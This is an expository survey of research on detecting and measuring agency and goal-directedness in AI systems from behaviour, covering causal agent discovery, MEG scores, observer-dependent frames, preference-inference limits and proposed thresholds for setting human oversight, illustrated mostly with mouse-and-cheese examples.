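In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can predict from behaviour alone, under generous assumptions. The system is an AI that always picks the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal model of causes and effects. In its training environment, this model is right about the effects of every action, a condition they call grounding. The observer knows the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has unlimited data from training, but can't see the internal model.

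Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. A helps all of these patients and B helps half of them. A hospital now wants to use the AI for people who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

Nobody has seen what either treatment does in the other 60 per cent of patients once the drug has changed their blood pressure. These patients may differ in other ways from those who had that level naturally. A therefore helps at least 40 per cent of all patients and might help everyone, while B could help between 20 and 80 per cent. Bellot and colleagues wrote down two internal models that fit the training data exactly. In one, A helps 80 per cent of patients who take the drug and B helps 20 per cent. In the other, A helps 40 per cent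 and B helps 80 per cent. An AI with either model would have behaved the same way throughout training.

The observer can rule out B only if A's worst case is better than B's best case. If the AI has no other information about the patient, and z stands for the new condition (here the level of blood pressure), the rule is

P(A helps and z) > P(B helps and z) + 1 − P(z)

where all the probabilities come from training. In the example, 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6. With the same success rates among patients who have this blood pressure, the rule would hold if they made up more than two thirds of the training group. The more often the new condition occurred in training, the more an observer can say about it.

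Bellot and colleagues then changed the assumptions. The figures below are lower bounds on the advantage that the AI might expect treatment A to have over B, and then B over A. An observer can rule out B if the first figure is above zero, and A if the second is.

| What the observer knows or assumes | A over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure, and the AI is grounded | −0.40 | −0.80 |
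| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a close proxy for health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No drug, but older patients, 90% of whom have this blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The bounds for older patients are not the tightest possible, so the AI might be more predictable there than they suggest. The last row follows from a theorem that covers every possible record. If the AI knows only that some part of its environment now works differently, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any action. A bounded agent that ignores small differences in utility is also harder to predict, because A's worst case has to beat B's best case by a margin. Data from several environments or knowledge of which variables affect which can narrow the bounds.

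These results are worst cases because they give full weight to internal models that most people would find contrived. An observer who considered simple models more probable could often make a confident forecast, though without a guarantee. But the results also assume much that a detector would have to establish, including that the system is an agent and what it wants. Even an agency score that established both with certainty might not narrow down the system's next action in a new environment at all.

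### Changing the world to find the agent

When data from one environment leave so much uncertain, an observer can change the environment and see what happens to the policy. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

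Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It can head left or right, and it ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and heading left 30 per cent. If the mouse knew the ice had become so slippery that it would usually go the wrong way, it should head left to end up on the right.

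The method starts with ordinary variables, which are the mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each of them has a mechanism variable that describes how it comes about. For the move, this is the mouse's policy, and for the other two it is the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. An experimenter who can set all of these variables proceeds as follows:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat this for every pair.
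2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, cut the effects that the first mechanism's ordinary variable has on anything further along. If the second mechanism still responds, the system cares about that variable for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
3. Cut the effects of the second mechanism's ordinary variable as well. If the response now disappears, the system was adapting for the sake of consequences.
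4. Where an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a utility and the variable at its end a decision. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The mouse stops adapting to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is only a means. It still adapts to where the cheese is, so the cheese is the utility and the move is the decision.

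The mouse has to be able to learn about each change. Kenton and colleagues suggest placing it in the grid repeatedly, so that it can adjust to earlier trials, and measuring its policy once its behavior has settled. They prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally, so the proof doesn't cover the slipping mice of the previous section. Another is that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they choose, which is realistic for a software simulation but not for a hospital.

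Experiments help considerably with narrow systems. They can reveal an agent from a single choice between two actions, which gives a compression test almost nothing to compress. The gain is largest for the prisoner, who scored zero on MEG. If the experimenter connects the left button to the door and tells the prisoner, the prisoner will press it, and will switch to the right button if the experimenter swaps the wires. The prisoner now counts as an agent because the experimenter has provided the opportunity that was missing.

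The thermostat fails the test because, if somebody converted its heater into a cooler, it would still switch the device on in a cold room. But designers who knew about the conversion would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards, as an agent. The finished policy generally isn't one, because it no longer adapts.

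The frozen Go network therefore fails too. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, it would keep surrounding territory. An ordinary cruise control would also fail, but one that kept re-estimating how the car responds to the throttle could pass. It is odd for a test of agency to rank a self-tuning cruise control above a strong Go player. This is also a problem for anyone concerned about harm, because a frozen policy can pursue its goal very effectively as long as the world works as it did in training. The definition is better suited to finding where a system's goals came from than to judging what the finished system can do.

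The result also depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms, as the earlier comparison with MEG showed. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition leaves this choice open. In their example, which side the cheese is on can count as either an ordinary variable or a mechanism.

Repeated trials partly solve the problem of telling mechanisms from ordinary variables. A mechanism is whatever stays the same long enough for the system to learn it, and an ordinary variable is whatever can differ from one trial to the next. This works in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when a trial begins and ends. Elsewhere the observer has to choose a timescale, and whether a system counts as an agent can depend on that choice. A thermostat that learned over several weeks how its heater behaves would count as an agent in a year-long study but not in a one-day study.

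The two approaches could be combined. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG in deliberately altered environments, which might separate goals that keep predicting behaviour from goals that fit only one set of conditions. In CliffWorld, walling off the nearest squares would separate them. Altering the maze would also remove the contrast between the two mice. If an experimenter carries each mouse past the entrance and starts it in either wing equally often, both find the cheese at 75 per cent of the forks and score 2.6 nats. If three quarters of the trials start in the left wing, both score 6.3 nats.

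## How much of the score comes from the observer's choices?

The two mice in the winged maze scored higher when the experimenter started them more often in the left wing, although neither mouse had changed. The starting point is only one of the choices an observer must make before calculating an agency score. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on such choices. They use four conditions, based largely on a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. According to Abel and colleagues, an observer must make a further choice before checking each condition, and the four choices together form a "reference frame".

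They argue for this informally and leave a proof to later work. MEG is precise enough to show how much a single choice can change the score.

### Where does the system end?

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person using it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary of an AI system can be similarly unclear. A learning program may contain a neural network and a random-number generator, and an observer can draw the boundary around the whole program or around only the last few layers of the network. Nan Jiang, whom Abel and colleagues cite, showed that this choice can even change which policy is optimal.

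Suppose a mouse's brain always picks the side with the cheese, but its legs carry it the wrong way one time in five. The mouse then finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and if the observer draws the boundary around the whole animal, its MEG score is 0.193. If the observer draws the boundary around the brain, the legs become part of the environment, like a slippery floor. The brain makes the only optimal choice every time, so it scores 0.693. Both scores are correct, but they describe different systems. The first is more useful for predicting what will happen to the cheese, and the second for working out what the brain is trying to do.

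The other conditions also depend on the observer's choices. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Kenton and colleagues can make this distinction precise with causal experiments, but they accepted that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. On adaptation, the engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A frozen Go network adapts if that means playing different moves in different positions, but not if it means changing how it responds to the same position.

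### Which options does the system have?

The observer also decides how finely to describe the system's actions. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese, and one observer records each movement as left or right. The mouse scores ln 2, or 0.69. Another observer records eight compass directions. If only one direction leads to the cheese, the same mouse scores ln 8, or 2.08. If four directions do, it scores ln 8 − ln 4, or 0.69 again.

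Finer descriptions therefore change this mouse's score only if they change the proportion of options that succeed. This is useful because irrelevant detail doesn't affect the score. But the proportion depends on the observer's list as well as on the world. An observer who added six absurd options, such as biting its own tail, to the mouse's original two, left and right, would also raise its score to 2.08.

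### A goal for every policy

The choice of utility functions can make a score meaningless. For any deterministic policy, meaning one that always gives the same action in the same situation, we can define utility as the number of times the system does what that policy prescribes. Only following the policy exactly maximises this utility, so every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some utility function and gets the highest possible MEG score for it. Abel and colleagues illustrate this triviality problem with a broken thermostat whose goal is the one temperature it can produce, and a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. For the same reason, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* advises against scoring a language model on how well it pursues the text it outputs.

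The opposite problem is that every policy is optimal if every outcome has zero utility. An observer who asks only whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some utility function can therefore never rule out complete indifference. MEG avoids this problem because a constant utility function always scores zero.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions two defences against triviality. The observer can exclude the system's own actions from the variables the utility may depend on, as in MEG, or penalise complicated utility functions. To compare them, imagine 100 trials in a two-armed maze, where the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm and the mouse can see it. The last column subtracts the length of the goal's description, converted to nats. Describing the goal of getting cheese takes 20 bits, turning right takes one, and an arbitrary list of 100 turns takes 100.

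| Mouse | Goal may reward its own actions | Goal may concern only the cheese | Any goal, minus its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an arbitrary list of turns | 69.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns right | 69.3 | 0 | 68.6 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 69.3 | 69.3 | 55.5 |

Both defences deal with the arbitrary list. But because "turn right" is a short goal, the penalty makes the mouse that always turns right look more like an agent than the mouse that goes to the cheese. An observer who uses a penalty therefore also needs to consider the rival hypothesis that the mouse is a device, as in Orseau and colleagues' test.

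Leaving out the actions works better here, but the observer can easily include them indirectly, because the arm where the mouse ends up reveals which way it turned. If the utility can depend on that arm and can change from trial to trial, the mouse with the arbitrary list scores 69.3 again. Allowing only one fixed value for each arm prevents this, but the mouse that always turns right would still score 69.3 for wanting to be in the right-hand arm. Leaving out the actions therefore depends on the observer choosing variables that matter for the goal and do not simply encode the behaviour.

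### Beliefs that make any behaviour rational

Even an ordinary goal such as cheese can fit any behaviour if the observer is free to invent the system's beliefs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, studied when an observer can consistently interpret a system as having beliefs and goals. The observer knows the system's complete policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. An interpretation is an imagined environment that takes the system's actions and returns sensor readings. It also produces a success signal that the system can't see. If no other policy would make at least one success more likely, the observer may treat the system as believing it is in this environment and wanting that success.

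Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For instance, if success is impossible whatever the system does, every policy is optimal. McGregor and colleagues also proved that a policy is uniquely optimal under some interpretation if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, the observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from that policy makes success impossible. A policy that makes random choices can't be uniquely optimal, because whenever it is optimal, the deterministic policies it mixes are optimal too.

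This gets round the defence of leaving out actions. An observer can say that the mouse with the arbitrary list wants only cheese, but believes that cheese arrives only after exactly those turns. MEG prevents this by calculating utility in the real environment, which in effect assumes that the system knows how its world works. That assumption is wrong for the mouse that always went to the wrong arm because the draught misled it.

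McGregor and colleagues found that requiring a system to revise its beliefs rationally as it receives new information does not rule out contrived beliefs if the system has unlimited memory and computing power. Any interpretation that is permissible at the start has an updated version that is permissible later. The system updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, while also assuming that it has not yet succeeded.

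For example, suppose a system needs one success, and its first step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the system can't tell whether it has. If the first step succeeded, action A would bring another success. If it failed, action B is the only way to succeed. The system should choose B, because its choice matters only if the first step failed, and B raises the probability of at least one success from 0.9 to 1. Two interpretations fit all the system's behaviour. It may now believe that its first step certainly failed, or it may believe that it has probably succeeded already and that further successes are worth nothing.

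Limits on memory can break this consistency. In a classic puzzle, an absent-minded driver can't remember whether he has already passed an exit, so his best policy is to turn off with some fixed probability. No interpretation of that policy updates in the way described above.

McGregor and colleagues describe their result about deterministic policies as a challenge for tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. The test can partly meet this challenge by giving contrived goals very small prior weights, but the observer has to choose those weights too. The framework has no criterion for deciding which permissible interpretation is better, or when one is more useful than a physical description. McGregor and colleagues call such a criterion a crucial missing component and suspect that it will come from bounded rationality.

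### A goal or a bias?

An observer who knows the environment and the complete policy still has to say how the system turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent this step as a planner, a function that takes a utility function and returns a policy, and that contains all of the system's skills and biases. The observer has to infer both the planner and the utility function from the policy they produce.

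Too many combinations fit. For any utility function at all, there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy, such as one that ignores its input and always returns that policy. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, an observer could say that:

- it wants cheese and plans well
- it wants to avoid cheese and always chooses the worst action for its goal
- it wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that leads to the cheese
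- it wants to make exactly the movements it makes

Further trials can't separate these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation.

Occam's razor does little to narrow the list, even though most of its entries look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a utility function. Running the planner on the utility function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The fixed rule and the desire for exact movements can both be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, which makes them almost as simple as any pair can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds only a few instructions. This requires the mild assumption that such basic operations are short in the chosen programming language.

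For people, a simplicity prior may even favour the wrong explanation. Suppose a person's policy takes 500 bits to describe, a contrived pair takes 520 and a realistic account of the person's desires and biases takes 800. The prior then favours the contrived pair by 280 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are long, because human biases are so detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account must include the strength of the effect for each good. It must also classify each odd choice as a mistake or a preference, and people disagree about that. For a chess program, the natural explanation may be about as short as the contrived ones, so the prior would favour none of them.

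The result applies to agency scores because a fixed rule with no goal is a device. If describing that rule takes at most a few instructions more or less than describing something that "wants cheese and plans well", simplicity can't reliably separate agents from devices. MEG avoids the problem by considering only planners that follow the softmax rule with some value of β. Armstrong and Mindermann call such commitments normative assumptions, because they define what counts as approximately rational and observation alone can't establish them. People usually agree about one another's goals, so they must share such assumptions. That agreement makes the assumptions reasonable for judging people, but less obviously so for judging an unfamiliar machine.

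A normative assumption may also be slightly wrong. The observer assumes one rule connecting utility to behaviour, while the system follows another. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which of these errors still let an observer with unlimited data infer a utility function that ranks all policies correctly, or at least has the right optimal policies.

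| Rule the observer assumes | Errors that leave the full ranking correct | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Exponential rule of Baker and colleagues | A wrong β | Any, if the best actions are still the most likely and no action is impossible |
| Maximum causal entropy, used in MEG | A wrong β | No simple description |

MEG fits β to the behaviour, so it corrects the one error that is always harmless under its rule. Skalse and Abate proved that almost no model is robust to a mistake about how the environment works or how much the system discounts the future. Suppose a mouse values each piece of cheese equally, but halves the value for every step it has to wait. It prefers one piece after one step (worth 0.5) to three pieces after four steps (worth 0.19). An observer who assumes that the value falls by only a tenth per step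 will conclude that the mouse values three pieces less than 1.4 times as much as one. If the observer calculated MEG from the number of pieces alone, the mouse would get the maximum score of 0.69, but with a negative β, as though it wanted as little cheese as possible.

These theorems strictly require the inferred utility to give exactly the right ranking or the right optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between utility functions, and still finds that a very mild error in the assumed rule can lead to a very large error in the inferred utility. This makes the fitted utility the least trustworthy output of a detector. A high score for it can be good evidence that behaviour is far from random, even if the utility is badly wrong.

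### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system and does not reveal a property of the system itself. They support this with variations on the mouse-and-cheese example, some of which can be answered with MEG's theorems.

The theorems cover the empty maze and the black hole, where MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available in the empty maze, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed towards cheese. That is true, but the score all behaviour shares there is the lowest on the scale.

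They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and accept that MEG's theorem about causal influence may cover it. If the stone has only one option, its maximum score is ln 1, which is zero. But the modeller has to decide how many options it has. A careless modeller might give it three, to go left, go right or stay, with cheese on one side. Because the stone always stays, it never gets the cheese, and it scores ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41, for avoiding cheese. The objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it does show that listing options the stone doesn't have can give it a positive score.

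It is harder to decide how narrowly to define a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. MEG can distinguish some of these goals if the environment offers the right alternatives. Suppose one door leads to cheddar, another to brie and a third to nothing. A mouse that always takes the cheddar scores 0.41 for the goal of cheese and 1.10 for the goal of cheddar. A mouse that chooses at random between the cheddar and the brie also scores 0.41 for cheese, but only 0.06 for cheddar.

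If cheddar is the only cheese on offer, the two goals get the same score. Every experiment leaves finer distinctions untested, such as whether the mouse wants cheddar only while somebody is watching. MEG gives no reason to prefer the simpler goal in these cases, because adding variables to the target can never lower the highest score. A penalty for complexity would break the tie, but the observer would again have to choose a language for describing goals. This objection still holds, but it applies to nearly every scientific hypothesis.

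In Rajcic and Søgaard's most serious example, a mouse that sees another walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. They stress how much computation this takes, but there is a problem even when the calculation is easy. Suppose there is cheese in both arms of a maze, and two mice that choose the same arm will fight and get nothing. If the second mouse always goes left, a first mouse that always goes right scores 0.69. If the second mouse tosses a coin, the first gets cheese half the time whatever it does, so it scores zero for the same behaviour. If both toss coins, neither could do better by changing its policy, yet both score zero. Two perfect players of rock-paper-scissors would also score zero against each other. None of MEG's theorems removes this dependence on the other player, so the objection holds fully in this case.

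Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system avoids the observer's choices, because different internal mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying the task from a network's raw weights. This is only weak evidence that goals leave no internal trace, since very different weights can perform the same calculation.

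Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study goal-directed behaviour in realistic simulations with several agents, where researchers can watch for features such as persistence without assuming any mental states. That would help with the two mice, but researchers would still have to choose what to simulate and what counts as persistence.

### Scores that other people can reproduce

A score can depend on an observer's choices and still be objective. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and anyone can check either one. MEG towards a known utility is deterministic, so anyone who uses the same grid, policy and reward should get the same score. The score for a fitted utility is less exact, because it depends on the neural network's random starting weights. For the optimal policy in CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues report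 a score of 34.3 ± 2.6 over several runs.

Physicists have a general rule for converting speeds from one frame to another, but MEG has only a few partial rules. For instance, rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, and adding target variables never lowers it. There is also no agreed way to choose a frame. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. Predictive power alone would not be enough, because a utility function that rewards a system's own actions predicts a deterministic policy perfectly.

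A relative score is still useful for comparisons. A developer who keeps the boundary, options, target variables and rationality model fixed can measure whether training has made a system more goal-directed under those choices. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such uses if researchers state their assumptions clearly and apply the measures only in suitable settings, so the practical disagreement is much smaller than their conclusion suggests.

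Observers can also vary their choices and report how the score changes. The mouse with unreliable legs pursues cheese better than chance wherever the observer draws the boundary, so the observer can confidently say that it favours cheese. The observer can't say anything about the mouse that always turns right without first naming a target.

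## Can any score be given a usable threshold?

An observer who has settled on a boundary, a list of options and a target still has to decide how high a score must be before acting on it. That depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose it costs F to flag a system that isn't an agent, for instance a day of an engineer's time, and M to miss one that is. The observer should flag the system if the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, this is the case when

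likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (prior odds against agency)

If one system in 1,000 is an agent, the prior odds against agency are 999 to 1. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the observer flags a system if the likelihood ratio in favour of agency exceeds about 10 (2.3 nats), which is equivalent to a posterior probability of agency above about 1 per cent. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off rises to 999 (6.9 nats), or a posterior probability of 50 per cent.

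We can try both cut-offs on two paths from the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues. The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon scored 6.85 nats in favour of an agent, a ratio of about 940. The one that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, scored 11.49 nats, a ratio of about 98,000. Both paths pass the lenient cut-off. The wasteful path also passes the strict one easily, but the direct path narrowly fails it.

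The direct route's failure is also easily reversed. It would pass if the observer thought that one system in 900 was an agent, or if the map had three balloons instead of four. With three balloons, each goal would start with a weight of one third instead of one quarter, which adds about 0.29 nats to the score. The decision rule correctly derives a cut-off from how bad each kind of mistake would be, but a difference of 0.06 nats is too small to be meaningful when changing the list of goals can shift the score by about five times as much.

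### Totals, averages and shares

The wasteful route scores higher partly because it is longer. Each action adds evidence, so the total score grows as more actions are recorded. Even a slight preference will eventually push the total past any cut-off. The mouse that moves towards the cheese nine times in ten passes the strict cut-off after about 19 moves, and one that does so six times in ten passes it after about 343.

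This would be harmless if the observer's list of devices were complete. If a system is a device drawn from the list in proportion to the weights, the chance that it ever passes a cut-off of 999 is at most 1 in 999, however long the observer watches. This bound follows from a general property of likelihood ratios, but it fails for a device that isn't on the list. For example, a clockwork toy that follows a stored sequence of moves through a maze looks more and more like an agent as the maze gets longer.

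Dividing by the number of steps instead would probably reverse the ranking. The wasteful route averages 0.17 nats per step, and the direct route averages more if it took fewer than 40 steps, though the paper doesn't state its length. A common navigation score, described by Lassiter and Bent (2026) in *Defining AI Agents*, also reverses the ranking. For a successful run, it divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, so the direct route gets 1 and the wasteful one gets 36/66, or 0.55.

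But averages favour easy cases, since a system makes fewer mistakes when the task is simple. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that a language model chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger. Suppose a model chooses it 97 per cent of the time on small grids and 79 per cent on large ones. If every square has one best move out of four and all mistakes are equally likely, the goal predicts the model's moves better than random choice does, by an average of 1.22 nats per move on the small grids and 0.64 on the large ones. With a cut-off of 1 nat per move, the same model pursuing the same goal would count as an agent only on the small grids. Totals could reverse the ranking, since eight moves on a small grid yield 9.7 nats and twenty on a large one yield 12.8.

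MEG invites a third kind of adjustment, because it has a known maximum. Dividing by this maximum gives a share between 0 and 1, which looks comparable across tasks. Unfortunately, the share depends on how the observer counts actions. Take a mouse that always goes to the cheese:

| How the observer describes its choice | MEG | Maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
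| Eight directions, four of which lead to the cheese | 0.69 | 2.08 | 0.33 |
| Left or right, plus nine choices that affect nothing | 0.69 | 6.93 | 0.10 |

The raw score is correctly the same in all three rows, and dividing by the maximum makes it differ. Dividing instead by the score of an optimal policy for the same goal gives 1 in every row, but this discards how unlikely success was by chance, which is what made success informative. A system that succeeds at a task where half of all random attempts succeed would get the same score as one that succeeds at a task where one in a million does.

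### Which score can carry a cut-off?

Dennett's criterion was that a system should be usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional and allows that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. Usefulness is therefore a good reason for someone to adopt the stance, but the stance becomes useful at a different point for a person playing against a chess program than for an engineer who can run a copy of it. A threshold based on usefulness also has little to do with consequences, since it would exclude a trading program that profits from being right 51 per cent of the time.

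Break-even compression counts a goal once it saves more bits than it takes to state. This is the decision rule with an implicit judgement that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and with the prior set by description length. If a goal takes 20 bits to state and a rival reflex takes one, the goal starts at odds of about 500,000 to 1 against. Those odds depend on the language chosen for the descriptions, not on how common agents are. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the observer should flag the system 6.6 bits before it breaks even.

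A posterior probability fits the decision rule best, because the observer can compare it directly with a cut-off set by how bad misses are relative to false alarms. But it is only as reliable as the prior. Orseau and colleagues gave agents and devices equal prior probability, and the triangle that moved at random ended with a 0.08 probability of being an agent. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 per cent, so the observer would flag the triangle as an agent. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the triangle's probability falls below 0.0001 and the observer would not flag it.

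MEG can't replace the likelihood ratio in the rule without further work. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* interprets it as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. A cut-off of 6.9 nats would therefore separate goal-seekers from systems that act at random, but most of the systems an observer wants to exclude are devices that behave in a regular way. MEG is also an average over episodes, so the observer has to multiply it by the number of episodes to get the weight of the evidence.

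The last column of the table below is written from the point of view of someone worried about what a system could cause by pursuing a goal.

| Criterion | What the observer has to choose | A case it puts in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's usefulness | The predictor's information and computing power | A chess program above a profitable trading program that is right 51% of the time |
| Break-even compression | A language for describing goals and mechanisms | A mouse that always turns right above one that goes to the cheese |
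| Posterior probability | A prior, a list of goals and a list of devices | A toy with stored moves level with a planner |
| Raw MEG | A target, a list of actions and a simulator | A cruise control above a strong Go network |
| MEG as a share of its maximum | The same | A thermostat above a strong Go network |

The last row is the most extreme. The thermostat scores its full maximum, a share of 1. The Go network scored at most 13.8 nats out of a maximum of about 530 in one game, a share of 0.03.

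The posterior is the best candidate in the table because its cut-off follows from a judgement of how bad each kind of error would be, which people can state and defend. Its weaknesses are in the lists and the prior, which are easier to correct than a cut-off that has no justification.

### Lines drawn by definition

Other researchers have set thresholds without measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) for deciding how much human oversight an AI system needs. Drawing on criteria that courts and philosophers use to infer intent, they would have evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

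- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipation of later consequences
- volition, or action that the system starts without a prompt
- temporal commitment, or persistence over time and through interruptions
- coherence, or a consistent fit between means and ends

The average of the five scores determines a level. Averages below 1.0 give level 0, and the higher levels begin at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. Oversight increases with the level. At moderate levels, the deployer might add approval checkpoints and restrict the system's tools. At the highest, Chiappetta and Mahari recommend human approval for every high-impact action, isolation from other systems and continuous evaluation.

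Their example is an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses unprompted and keeps to its aims over many drafts. They score it at about 3.0, or 15 points out of 20, which puts it at level 3. If one evaluator gave it one point less on one dimension, the average would fall to 2.8 and the assistant would drop to level 2. Equal weights also let a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. A system with 4 on four dimensions and 0 on purpose averages 3.2, so it reaches level 3 without any stable objective.

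FIT's advantage over the scores in the table is that it ties each level to something a deployer can do. It also has five levels, so a small error usually moves a system by one level at most. But Chiappetta and Mahari haven't yet applied it to a real system. They call the cut-offs provisional, expect them to vary between fields, and leave open whether different evaluators would agree. The figure of 3.6 therefore currently has no more support than 3.4 or 3.8 would.

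*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes the opposite choice about missing parts. It defines an agent as a system with five elements: standing intent, perception of its situation, appraisal of what matters, selection under constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A system that lacks any of them isn't an agent, however capable it may be. The definition is explicitly "a floor, not a score". This rules out the system with no purpose that FIT would place at level 3. But the five elements may be present only in part, so somebody still has to set a cut-off for each one, such as how much of an intent is enough.

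A third proposal looks at how a system handles information. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory. Its output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise, so anybody who knows the factor can work back to the input. A Class II system has an internal state that carries traces of past inputs, but the rule that transforms its inputs stays fixed. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to the system's own activity:

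output now = T(input now) + noise

next T = G(present T, output now)

Here T is the transformation and G is the rule for updating it. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

Their evidence is three simulations. The first is a thermostat, although its switch follows a clock and not the signal it receives. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier. The third is a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. The researchers fed each a regular wave and plotted output against input. The thermostat produced two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, a sign of memory. The adaptive one traced a loop that gradually drifted. When the researchers raised the frequency from 0.1 to 10 hertz, the adaptive memristor's sensitivity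 climbed after 30 to 40 seconds, while the ordinary one's settled at a constant value.

The simulations show that the three examples behave differently, which their equations already guaranteed. They don't show that the third class has anything to do with agency. It is also unclear whether the border between the second and third classes is a property of the systems themselves. If we count the adaptive memristor's few extra, slowly changing quantities as part of its internal state, a single fixed rule governs everything it does, and it becomes a Class II system. Kagan and colleagues' own examples are also inconsistent. They list on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, in Class II.

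Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an agent, since the best poker player may lose through bad luck. They also object that if agency depended on an observer's frame of reference, it would be a property of the perspective and not of the system. Yet their own measurements use only inputs and outputs, and they say they don't aim to quantify adaptivity precisely. A necessary condition could in any case only rule systems out as agents, not identify them as agents. Like Kenton and colleagues' causal test, this one would rule out the frozen Go network, whose rule no longer changes. That makes it a poor test where failing to detect an agent could do serious harm.

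Lassiter and Bent's survey uses a different set of five dimensions, including learning and autonomy. They report that the word "agent" has no standard definition, and that people apply it to systems that call tools, systems that pursue an objective over many steps, and systems that adapt over time. Choosing between these ways of separating agents from non-agents is mostly a choice of vocabulary until somebody tests them against cases with known answers.

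### How to test a cut-off

To test a threshold, an experimenter needs reference systems whose training or construction is known. Some should have learned to pursue a definite objective, with varying levels of skill. Others should be random policies, lookup tables of fixed responses, and recordings of an agent's moves. The experimenter sets the threshold using some of these systems, counts how many of the rest it misclassifies, and then repeats the count in environments not used to set it.

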